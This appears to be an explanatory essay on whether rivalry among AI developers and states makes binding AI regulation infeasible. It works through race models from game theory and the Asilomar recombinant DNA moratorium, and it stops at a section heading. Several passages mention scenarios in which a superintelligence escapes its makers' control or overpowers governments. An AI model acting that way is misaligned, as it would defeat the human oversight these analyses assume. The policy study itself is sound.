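# Can AI be governed despite competition? The coordination objection and the precedent of the Asilomar recombinant DNA rules

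## The argument that competition makes AI regulation infeasible

AI governance is the set of laws, technical standards, company policies and international agreements meant to steer how artificial intelligence is developed and used. Much of it deals with everyday matters such as privacy or the labelling of synthetic images. The dispute over competition is mostly about rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. In 2026 these include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

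Many people believe that no government can hold AI companies to strict rules, because any company or country that holds back will fall behind one that does not. This is the competition objection. Companies compete for customers, capital and staff. States compete for economic and military power, and the versions of the objection quoted below are mostly about the United States and China. Individual researchers also compete, for discoveries and jobs, and they matter to the argument because they can decline work that a company or state wants done.

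Economists would call this a coordination problem, because all the parties would do better by acting together but each has reason not to act alone. Fountain (2026), in *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, a report for the US broadcaster NPR, describes a situation in which no one wants to slow down unless everyone does. On that description, everyone might slow down if they could count on the others to do the same, which is more hopeful than a situation in which each gains by racing whatever the others do.

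### What "regulation" may mean

The objection is much more plausible against some kinds of regulation than against others. A mild example is the executive order President Trump signed in June 2026, which invites developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review. Participation is voluntary, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), so the order is not a binding rule in the sense of one whose breach somebody detects and punishes with a fine, a prosecution or the loss of funding.

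Making a test compulsory does not necessarily give the government control over a model's release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework under which CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards and testing, must evaluate a model before its release. CAISI cannot block the release, and the developer can release the model if CAISI has not finished by a deadline. The requirement is therefore effective only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to finish its evaluations on time.

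Stricter proposals give an authority the power to refuse, and still stricter ones limit training and research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty of November 2025, would have an international body class restricted AI research as controlled or prohibited, and would bar member states from funding, hosting, teaching or publishing the prohibited kind. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill in the US Congress that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

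A pause, or moratorium, is an agreed suspension of specified work, either for a fixed time or until the parties meet some condition. An ordinary safety rule lets the work continue under conditions. Pacing falls between the two. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, brought the term into wide use in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) uses it to mean slowing the growth of AI capabilities enough for safety work to keep up, without halting training or technical progress.

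### The objection in five steps

Stated in full, the objection runs as follows.

1. Moving faster than rivals brings a large advantage.
2. One party's restraint costs it that advantage and barely lowers the total risk, because the others carry on.
3. The parties cannot escape by agreement, since nobody can verify or enforce an agreement that covers all the parties that matter.
4. Governments are rivals too, so they will not impose strict rules on their own developers, or will not keep them.
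5. Hence binding regulation of AI is infeasible.

Steps 1 and 2 explain why a single company will not stop by itself, and why competitors gradually lower their safety standards to match one another's cuts in a race to the bottom. But rivalry between companies does not establish the conclusion, because a law can bind every competitor within a country at once. A company that would never slow down alone loses much less when its domestic rivals must slow down too. Such laws are the usual remedy for a race to the bottom.

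The argument therefore depends mainly on steps 3 and 4. Step 3 concerns verification, meaning outside checks on whether a party is keeping its word. Step 4 includes regulatory competition, in which governments loosen their rules to keep or attract research and industry. Anyone who thinks the United States could regulate its own developers without losing too much has rejected step 4, at least for that country, whatever they think about China.

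### Who has made the argument

Most people who use the argument state only one or two of its steps and leave the rest implied. When Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026, he said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto, who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*. The remark amounts to step 1, with no claim about verification. It is also evidence for step 4, because the president is one of the people who would have to impose the rules.

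In January 2026 Amodei published an essay on the dangers of AI. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology* summarised him as "saying flat out that others will go ahead regardless", which is step 2 of the argument. In the September essay Amodei did ask for a slowdown, but only if it did not let China overtake the United States and its allies, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported.

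People who worry a great deal about AI have also raised this objection in earlier debates. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, collected the reasons she had heard for not trying to slow it down. She attributes to the blogger Scott Alexander roughly the argument that a slowdown would mostly affect the United States and the more careful companies, so the reckless would get there first, and that coordinating the whole world looks wildly difficult when some countries are "large, scary, and hard to talk to". This argument covers steps 2 and 3 and is probably the fullest early statement of the objection among those quoted here.

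The failure of the 2023 pause letter is weaker evidence that competition makes AI regulation infeasible than people sometimes claim. Hundreds of people, including Elon Musk, called for a pause, and The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* notes that the race continued, driven by competition between companies and by China's advances. But the letter was a voluntary appeal, and steps 1 and 2 would lead us to expect such an appeal to fail even if a law would have worked. Some of those who ignored it also had reasons unrelated to competition. Amodei says that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones.

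The Tribune raises the further obstacle that US antitrust law might forbid large companies from agreeing among themselves on restraint. If so, this gives step 3 some support for private agreements. But a legislature that wanted such an agreement could change the law to allow it.

### Infeasible, costly or undesirable

A policy is infeasible if the parties could not adopt or sustain it even if they wanted to. It is burdensome if they could do so only by giving up something else they value, and undesirable if they should not do it even if they can. Arguments against AI regulation often shift between these three claims, but the competition objection is strictly a claim that regulation is infeasible.

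Much of the opposition to Amodei's proposals is of the last kind. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026), an opinion column, argues that large firms can absorb compliance costs more easily than newcomers, and that an international regime might import foreign limits on speech. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, complained that Amodei had nothing to say about controlling the officials who would hold the off switch, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Both complaints depend on the rules working well enough to do harm. People can also think regulation infeasible for reasons that have little to do with rivals. Grace quotes Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who expected regulation of research to fail because voters, politicians and businesses all like what research brings them.

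In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", that AI has great benefits, and that he believes people can build it safely. But he also asks for binding federal law, with compulsory risk assessments, compulsory testing, and a speed limit on the use of AI to build its own successors.

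Only the first of Amodei's reasons concerns competition, and it does not show that regulation is infeasible. It explains why a pause by democratic countries alone would be bad, but not whether a pause by everybody is possible or whether he would want one. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks Amodei to state whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties, and presumes that he would not. If that guess is right, Amodei's case against a pause rests mostly on the benefits of AI and his confidence in safe development, and less on rivals than it seems to.

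One can consistently think a pause infeasible and a law feasible if the objection is a matter of degree. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's estimate that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. The speed limit he wants would prevent a new model from being used to develop its successors for 60 to 90 days. If this delayed American progress by the full 60 to 90 days and Chinese developers did not slow down, one such delay would use up between a sixth and a half of a six-to-twelve-month lead, while an open-ended pause would use up all of it.

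This calculation is crude. The waiting period would recur with each generation of models, and six to twelve months is Amodei's upper range, so the actual lead may be shorter. But most other work could continue during the wait, so the real delay would be shorter than the nominal one. Amodei also thinks policy can lengthen the lead, through limits on the sale of advanced chips to China. The calculation does show that steps 1 and 2 depend on quantities. A rule that causes a delay shorter than the lead is "costly" in the sense above, and it is infeasible only if the setback is more than a government will accept.

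Pausing and regulating are also less distinct than Amodei's wording suggests. According to Common Dreams, his proposals include safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing their models further. A company that cannot meet a threshold would have to pause until it could.

### The reply from precedent

The historical example most often used to answer this argument comes from molecular biology. In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different sources. Some feared that organisms carrying it might be dangerous. They called for a moratorium on certain experiments, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California, and drew up recommendations that later became conditions of public funding. If scientists in a competitive field accepted binding rules, competition alone does not make such rules infeasible.

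This argument is logically sound, but it refutes only the general claim. A defender of the objection can reply that rivalry over AI is stronger, or that cheating is easier, so the question becomes how similar the two cases are. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) compared AI with recombinant DNA and cited a 2015 study of Asilomar by Grace, which found several similarities, including the novelty of the risks and the difficulty of reasoning about them. Grace also examined the scientists' exposure to legal liability, the prospect of legislation, commercial involvement and the size of the field, any of which might make Asilomar a poor guide to AI.

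Some scholars object to the precedent for another reason. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, calls the standard account of Asilomar "near-mythic" and sees the meeting's legacy as an approach to self-governance, in which people make the rules for their own conduct. Blue and Hogan (2024) criticise the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, for copying problematic aspects of the Asilomar model, including an invitation-only conference, when it drew up principles for AI. These objections concern who made the rules and don't address whether rivals followed them.

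Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the best-known version of the reply in *Human Compatible* (2019). He treats "You can't control research" as one of several excuses for inaction among people who accept that the risks are real. Before turning to history, he argues that the excuse is mostly irrelevant, because people who warn about AI are usually asking for work on one design problem, machines that pursue badly specified objectives, rather than for a ban. He concedes that preventing superintelligent AI altogether would require some constraints on research.

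His history has two parts, which support different conclusions. For recombinant DNA, he describes a moratorium followed by safety guidelines matched to the risk of each experiment, with a few classes of experiment ruled out, such as those involving toxin genes. He credits the moratorium to two meetings at Asilomar, in 1973 and 1975, but Russo, in *Reconsidering Asilomar*, traces the call for it to a group of scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg, before the 1975 meeting. Since most of the research went ahead, this is a precedent for safety rules.

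Russell's example of outright restraint is human germline editing, the alteration of a genome in ways that children inherit. He writes that US National Institutes of Health guidelines have barred funding approval for it since 2000, and that more than fifty countries followed with legal prohibitions. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui drew an international outcry when he announced that he had edited human embryos, at least two of which had led to live births. Russell nevertheless judges the consensus "almost completely successful", and adds that, contrary to sceptics' fears, the work did not move underground or into unregulated countries. This record is evidence against steps 2 and 3 of the argument.

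Yet Russell calls the lesson for AI "mixed". Germline editing is easy to identify, needs specialised equipment and human subjects, and falls within reproductive medicine, which governments already supervise closely. General-purpose AI has none of these features, so step 3 may hold for AI even though it failed for embryo editing. Russell does not discuss another difference, which is that a country that edited embryos would wait decades for any benefit. Step 1 was therefore probably weak for embryo editing from the start.

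Russell also wrote in 2019 that nobody had yet proposed a plausible form for a regulation to curtail AI research. The draft treaty of 2025 and Amodei's waiting period are both detailed enough to argue about, though their plausibility is disputed.

Grace's 2022 essay is broader and more combative. She lists technologies that she guesses are valuable but that people have held back for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food, human cloning and recombinant DNA. One example is a US ban on human trials of strep A vaccines that lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed, by her figure, 500,000 people a year worldwide. She concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people suppose. She points out that countries with different cultures became similarly cautious about human genetic modification without explicit agreement,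 although the technology would have made them more competitive. If that is right, step 3 requires too much, because similar rules can develop separately in different places when governments have similar interests.

Her second complaint is that people tend to treat any pressure above zero as irresistible, and any rule that would miss one dangerous project as worthless. This seems to be the best short explanation of how people get from step 2 to step 5. Her list is less decisive, because its values are, as she says, guesses, and because it mixes technologies that would give their first owner a lasting lead with others, such as fracking, where a latecomer loses little. Only the first kind tests the competition objection. She also claims no strong view on whether anyone should slow AI research down.

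She argues that if only the fear of China pressing ahead stops the United States from passing laws, then China is very well placed to propose that both countries slow down. So far the public offers have come from the American side. Alberto reports that Xi Jinping dismissed Amodei's September proposal as a "Cold War playbook". This is weak support for step 3, because Amodei had combined cooperation on safety with continued limits on the chips China could buy, and Beijing might respond differently to an offer that bound both countries equally.

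## The games behind the objection

Whether an offer of mutual restraint can succeed depends on what each side would do if it believed the offer. A company that felt sure its rival would pace might pace too, or it might take the chance to get ahead. These are different games in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A company that would pace alongside its rival mainly needs reassurance, while one that would exploit the rival's restraint needs a reason not to, such as a fine.

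Most people who state the competition objection don't say which kind of company they have in mind. *Who will put on the brakes first?*, in the Financial Express, repeats the complaint that no company wants to be the only cautious one. That complaint fits both games. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 blog post, quotes a blunter version from Hunter Ash: "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." Ash's version does suggest that each side would race even if its rival had stopped.

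### Two firms that can race or pace

Suppose two firms each decide whether to pace or race without knowing what the other will choose. The payoffs below are invented and stand for whatever the firms care about, such as profit. Firm A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B paces, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by pacing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by pacing. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, though they would get 3 each if both paced. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual racing is its only Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither player can do better by changing its own choice alone. A promise to pace doesn't help even if the other firm believes it, because that firm still gains 2 by racing.

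These payoffs leave out accidents. Suppose that racing by either firm risks a disaster that would hurt both, with an expected loss of 3 to each. (An expected loss is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability, so a 10% chance of losing 30 is an expected loss of 3.) Subtracting 3 from both firms' payoffs whenever at least one of them races gives a different game.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
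| A paces | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |
| A races | 2, −3 | −2, −2 |

A now does better by pacing if B paces (3 against 2) and by racing if B races (−2 against −3), so mutual pacing and mutual racing are both equilibria. This is an assurance game, which some writers call a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. If A thinks B will pace with probability p, pacing is worth 3p − 3(1 − p) on average and racing is worth 2p − 2(1 − p). These are equal at p = 0.5, so A should pace if it thinks B is at least 50% likely to pace.

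The size of the accident loss determines which game the firms are in. If the loss is L, racing against a pacing rival gives a firm a payoff of 5 − L, and the game remains a prisoner's dilemma until L exceeds 2. Above that, a firm should pace if it thinks the probability that its rival will pace is at least 1/(L − 1). The firms therefore need less trust in each other as the shared danger grows, with the threshold falling from 50% for a loss of 3 to 25% for a loss of 5 and about 11% for a loss of 10.

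But however large this loss is, it isn't worthwhile to pace against a rival that is certain to race. One racer is enough to expose both firms, so A would give something up by pacing and be no safer, which is step 2 of the objection. This assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If two hurried projects are more likely to go wrong than one, and the second adds more than 1 to the expected loss, A should pace even while B races.

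Both firms also have to believe in the danger. If A expects a loss of 3 and B expects none, B will race no matter what A does, and A, knowing this, does best to race too.

### How large a penalty must be

A penalty can solve a prisoner's dilemma, but reassurance cannot. Using the payoffs without the accident loss, suppose that a regulator detects racing with probability q and imposes a fine F, so the expected fine is qF. Racing against a pacing rival then yields 5 − qF, which is less than the 3 from pacing once qF exceeds 2. Racing against a racing rival yields 1 − qF, which is less than the zero from pacing once qF exceeds 1. So when qF exceeds 2, pacing is the best choice whatever the rival does. If the regulator catches one breach in four (q = 0.25), the fine must exceed 8, which is more than the 5 a firm earns by racing alone. If it catches one in two, a fine above 4 is enough. No firm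 can pay more than it owns, so once fines reach that limit, only better detection can strengthen the rule.

If qF lies between 1 and 2, the penalty is too small to keep both firms pacing. Each firm does best to race if the other paces and to pace if the other races, a game known as "chicken". One firm may then comply while the other races and treats the fine as a cost of doing business.

A law that applies to only one of the two firms also fails, because the other will race and leave the first with nothing. The penalty has to apply to both, which is why Financial Express favours common rules for all frontier developers.

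The accident loss also lowers the fine needed to deter racing. In the assurance game, racing is better only when the rival races, and then only by 1, so any expected fine qF above 1 makes pacing the best choice whatever the rival does. With q = 0.25, the fine has to exceed 4 instead of 8.

### Racing to the Precipice

Real developers can do more than race or pace, since they can skip some precautions and keep others. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents an early model of this choice. In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins.

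A weaker team can therefore beat a stronger one by skipping more precautions. The maximum skill level, µ, measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. At µ = 2, the difference in skill between the most and least skilled possible teams is twice what a team can gain by dropping all its precautions.

The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

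Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en), or at full safety if µ is at least en. When µ is smaller, every team cuts safety by the same amount, which raises the danger for all of them without improving any team's chance of winning. This race to the bottom is in effect a prisoner's dilemma with many players and a continuous range of choices.

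Armstrong and colleagues then solve the model for teams that know their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
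| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Throughout the table, risk rises with the number of teams. It also rises with enmity, except for two teams that know no capabilities, whose risk is zero in both rows. A team with many rivals probably won't win, so it gives up little by cutting safety and improves its chance of winning. But adding teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. Only the weak teams cut safety then, and a weak team rarely beats four others. At µ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%.

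More surprisingly, information can increase the danger. A team that doesn't know its relative capability chooses its precautions for the average case, while one that learns it is weak has reason to gamble on taking fewer. When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level, s, depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. The runner-up could overtake by cutting its safety to just below s − Δ, for an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The leader can therefore make overtaking pointless by lowering its safety to Δ/e. With full enmity (e = 1) and a lead of only 0.1, this means accepting a 90% risk of disaster.

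The authors suggest that teams could reduce the danger by building trust, sharing technology or merging. They are more hesitant about secrecy, because it can also make agreements harder to reach.

One of their assumptions may make racing look more attractive than it is. They value a disaster at 0, and at the maximum enmity of 1, a team considers losing to a rival just as bad. Most people would presumably rather see a competitor succeed than see everyone dead.

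### When disaster is worse than losing

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that the usual case for racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is self-defeating. A state has a strategic reason to race only if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. But a rival that believed this might attack before the project was finished. To provide that advantage, the system would probably have to improve so fast that its makers could lose control of it. And whoever controlled it could overpower their own government. Katzke and Futerman conclude that both the United States and China would prefer that neither country build it.

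They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 each if both states hold back, 1 each if both race, and 2 for a lone racer, with nothing for the state left behind. (The printed table seems to reverse the last two, but their text describes this order.) A state should then hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival doing the same is at least one-ninth, or about 11%. Imperfect inspections could therefore be good enough, because they only have to keep each side's confidence in the other above that level.

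The numbers are illustrative, and the 11% depends on whether governments really prefer mutual restraint to sole possession. *The Manhattan Trap* itself gives an example of a state that would race. In it, the United States believes that it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence, and that China has a 20% chance of building one if America does not. Racing then carries a 10% risk of the worst outcome and holding back carries a 20% risk, so a state that cares only about survival races. If the estimate for China fell below 10%, the same state would hold back. A state that also wanted the benefits of sole possession would need a stronger reason to hold back.

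Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the think tank RAND, work out what the ranking depends on instead of assuming it. In their model, exactly one of two countries will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most work that now needs human thought. The country that builds it gets A and the other gets B. Both lose c if either has accelerated at the expense of safety. A country that accelerates against a slower rival raises its chance of building AGI from 0.5 to 1 − x, where x is the slower country's chance. Its expected gain from this better chance is (0.5 − x)(A − B).

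If this gain is greater than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in what the paper calls a coordination game, with the same two equilibria as the assurance game above. For example, if first place is worth 10, second place is worth 2 and the slower country still wins a quarter of the time, the gain is 2, and any shared cost above 2 makes it a coordination game. So people who disagree about whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma may disagree about how dangerous haste is, or about how much it improves the odds of winning. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), also written for RAND, finds that adding cumulative risks could create conditions for cooperation.

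#### Four outcomes for unequal rivals

These examples treat the rivals as equals, but *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), models a "Frontrunner" and a "Laggard". It comes from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence and so has an interest in the answer. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival wins safely, where W is the winner's advantage. Both get −C if the winner loses control, and C can exceed 1. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a win by a racing state carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, while a win by a pausing state carries none.

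Depending on these quantities and on the capability gap, the states end up in one of four "worlds":

- Safe Harmony, where both pause and no other outcome is stable.
- Preemption, where both race. This includes the prisoner's dilemma.
- Trust, where mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, as in an assurance game.
- Subversion, where the Frontrunner pauses and the Laggard races in the hope of overtaking it.

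The formulas in the appendix show how much states must fear losing control for each world to arise. If the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything (W = 1) and chance has little effect on who wins, Preemption gives way to Trust once C reaches about 1.6, and Trust gives way to Safe Harmony at about 8.9. This means a state would join a mutual pause if it considered losing control about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, but would pause on its own only if the ratio were almost nine. If the winner's advantage is 0.7 instead of 1, the thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9.

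Subversion requires a clear leader. Suppose the Frontrunner would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. For values of C between about 1.4 and 3.6, it pauses while the Laggard races, and the Laggard then wins about 38% of the time. In a September 2026 column for The New Indian Express, Aditya Sinha says that Amodei's plan to slow down while restricting China's chips assumes this situation, and objects that in the model a shortage of chips does not make the Laggard stop. The formulas support his objection, since the wider the gap, the more fear the Laggard needs before it will pause. But a wider gap also makes the Laggard less likely to win by racing. If the Frontrunner would win 99% of the time when both made the same choice, a Laggard that raced while the Frontrunner paused would win only about 4% of the time.

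The model's biggest weakness is how it defines a pause. When both states pause, one of them still wins and builds superintelligence with no risk at all. This is closer to slow, perfectly safe development than to an ordinary moratorium, during which nobody would have superintelligence. A state that expected great benefits from the technology might accept slow development but refuse a moratorium.

Roussel and colleagues also chose the 15% themselves. Sinha calls it a survey median, but they arrive at it from several surveys, including median estimates of around 5% for human extinction and a finding that 38% to 51% of researchers see at least a 10% chance of outcomes that bad. At 5%, evenly matched states would join a mutual pause only when C reached about 2.9. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, polls and the safety summits of 2023 and 2024 as evidence that governments see C as rising.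 Although these are reasonable evidence of concern, they only weakly indicate what a government would give up.

### Repeated play and hidden progress

In most of these models each party chooses once, but developers revise their plans all the time. If our two firms play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, each can pace as long as the other does and race forever after a breach. A firm that breaks the arrangement gets 5 once and then 1 in each later round, instead of 3 every time. Even with no regulator, pacing is the better choice if the chance of another round is always at least 50%. If the rival needs two rounds to notice the breach, the firm that breaks the arrangement gets 5 twice, and the required chance rises to about 71%.

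Abraham and colleagues point out two limits to this sort of cooperation. First, if the firms know which round is the last, they will race in it because no punishment can follow. They will then have no reason to pace in the round before, and so on back to the first. Second, the arrival of AGI might end the game. Cooperation is easier while AGI seems distant and careful development brings good returns in the meantime. It gets harder as the chance of AGI in the next round grows, so an agreement might work for years and then fail as AGI gets close, when it matters most.

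The most developed treatment of this problem, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), appeared shortly after Amodei's September essay. Fudenberg and Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, analyze when two firms that care only about profit would pace themselves without government intervention. In their model, each firm can change its speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and disaster is a risk only when the more capable firm has moved ahead of that research. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, which is their only reason to avoid one.

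When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind the paper mainly studies, in which firms respond to current capabilities and the state of safety research. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both possible, and at high risk only pacing is. Faster safety research and more patient firms both favour pacing, but the racing equilibrium can persist even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can. For firms that begin level, this is roughly the sequence from Preemption through Trust to Safe Harmony, and the result does not depend on assuming any concern for the public.

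Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm's internal progress stays hidden until it deploys a model, the firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, more information increases the danger. The results differ mostly because of timing. Armstrong's teams choose their precautions once, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt them to cut more. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to a breach, and they need information to do it. Since developers can change course between models, Fudenberg and Koh's result is probably the better guide to an agreement among them. The result in *Racing to the Precipice* may still apply to a final sprint that leaves nobody time to react.

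### Assumptions about payoffs, players and prizes

Nobody has measured the payoffs in any of these games. *The Manhattan Trap* argues for a ranking, the Leuven authors take a risk estimate from surveys, and others assign a game to a situation. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI safety based on game theory, matches capability races to the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt. Those matches are plausible, and a company could be in both games at once, willing to adopt a safety test if its rivals do but unwilling to delay an AI model under any circumstances. A game-theoretic model can show what would follow from given payoffs, and so whether a claim such as "racing is inevitable" needs an extra premise, but it cannot show that companies or governments have those payoffs.

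The number of players matters too. Roussel and colleagues defend their two-state model by arguing that a few places hold most of the necessary computers and talent, but they expect additional states to make a pause harder. The assurance game above suggests how much harder. Suppose there are five firms, and one racer is enough to spoil the outcome for the rest. A firm must now be at least 50% confident that all four rivals will pace, which requires about 84% confidence in each one if their decisions are independent. This is a serious problem for voluntary restraint but a smaller one for a law that covers all five firms.

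Treating a state as a single player hides the games played within it. The Leuven paper mentions that a governing party trying to win the next election may make choices that are bad for the country in the long run. Similarly, a company could lobby against a rule that would benefit the country, or even the company's own industry as a whole.

Several of the models also assume that the race ends once one side wins. Abraham and colleagues do give the second country some benefit. They list as a possible extension the case where it gains more than the first, perhaps by learning from the leader's efforts, and in their equations neither country would then want to accelerate. The Leuven model ends when one state builds superintelligence, although the loser might carry on and have its own disaster. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms earn profits throughout, and low risk still leads to racing.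 Step 1 of the objection therefore does not require a winner-take-all race.

### A laboratory test

Experiments can at least test whether people behave as the models predict. An earlier model, *To regulate or not* (2019), describes a race between careful developers, who pay for safety and move slowly, and careless ones, who move faster but risk a setback that destroys their gains. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) turned a similar race into a game for 338 people recruited online.

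The players competed in pairs for at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. A "Safe" choice moved a player forward one step, and an "Unsafe" choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also earned more in each round, and whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points. But a player who won or tied could lose everything. This risk grew with the share of Unsafe choices the player had made, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

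Neither of the main preregistered predictions came true. People facing a maximum risk of 90% did not choose Unsafe significantly less often than people facing 60%, and a separate test of their attitudes to risk did not predict their choices.

The authors then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players tended to copy their opponents. For a player who had just chosen Safe in a level race, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. People who wanted to be careful only with a careful partner would behave this way, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes that the AI race is an assurance game. But copying also means that one careless player can lead the other to be careless.

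The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but the difference was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates are slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that they found these associations after the fact and that the associations do not establish cause and effect.

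The design also limits what we can learn about AI from the experiment. Two Unsafe players earned 2 each per round and two Safe players only 1 each, so within a round both players earned more by racing than by showing restraint, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player's carelessness also endangered only that player's own winnings. The experiment therefore did not test what happens when one player's haste can ruin both, and that shared risk turns the two firms' prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

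## How biologists paused recombinant DNA research

Molecular biologists in the early 1970s competed to publish discoveries first, but they may also have shared a risk, because a dangerous microbe that escaped from one laboratory could infect people who had nothing to do with its work. In 1974 a group of leading researchers asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments, and as far as anyone knows, all of them did.

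### A cancelled experiment

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, wanted to find out whether a virus could carry foreign genes into animal cells. He chose SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. According to Donald Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), some batches of polio vaccine had contained SV40, and many recipients had antibodies to it. Fredrickson became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of the research, soon after these events.

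Janet Mertz, a graduate student who joined Berg's laboratory in December 1970, planned to put SV40 genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, so that the bacteria would copy them. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reconstructs her work from archives. By June 1971 she had isolated a suitable plasmid, a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside a bacterium, and shown that she could put the purified plasmid back into *E. coli*. That month she described her plan in a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York and told the class that "we were almost on the verge of genetic engineering".

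Robert Pollack, who taught the course, telephoned Berg on 28 June to object. SV40 makes human cells in culture look like tumour cells, and Pollack thought it reckless to grow its genes in a gut bacterium. Berg recalled that he was "quite annoyed" and argued back, according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015), which collects the recollections of many participants. But he consulted colleagues, and most of them disliked the plan too. David Baltimore, a virologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thought the chance of harm was small but could not argue that it was zero. Berg postponed the experiment. Sheldon Krimsky, a sociologist who wrote a history of the controversy, says that Berg also considered how much he was likely to learn from it, so he may not have been giving up an experiment he valued highly.

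Mertz probably had more to lose. She recalled being upset that people wanted her to drop "a really good thesis project", but decided within a week that she did not want to be responsible for even a tiny chance of killing a million people. Pollack admitted that he could object without risking his career, because he did not need the technique. If he had been using it, he said, he would probably have found his "own rationalization for not worrying about it".

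### From one laboratory to the whole field

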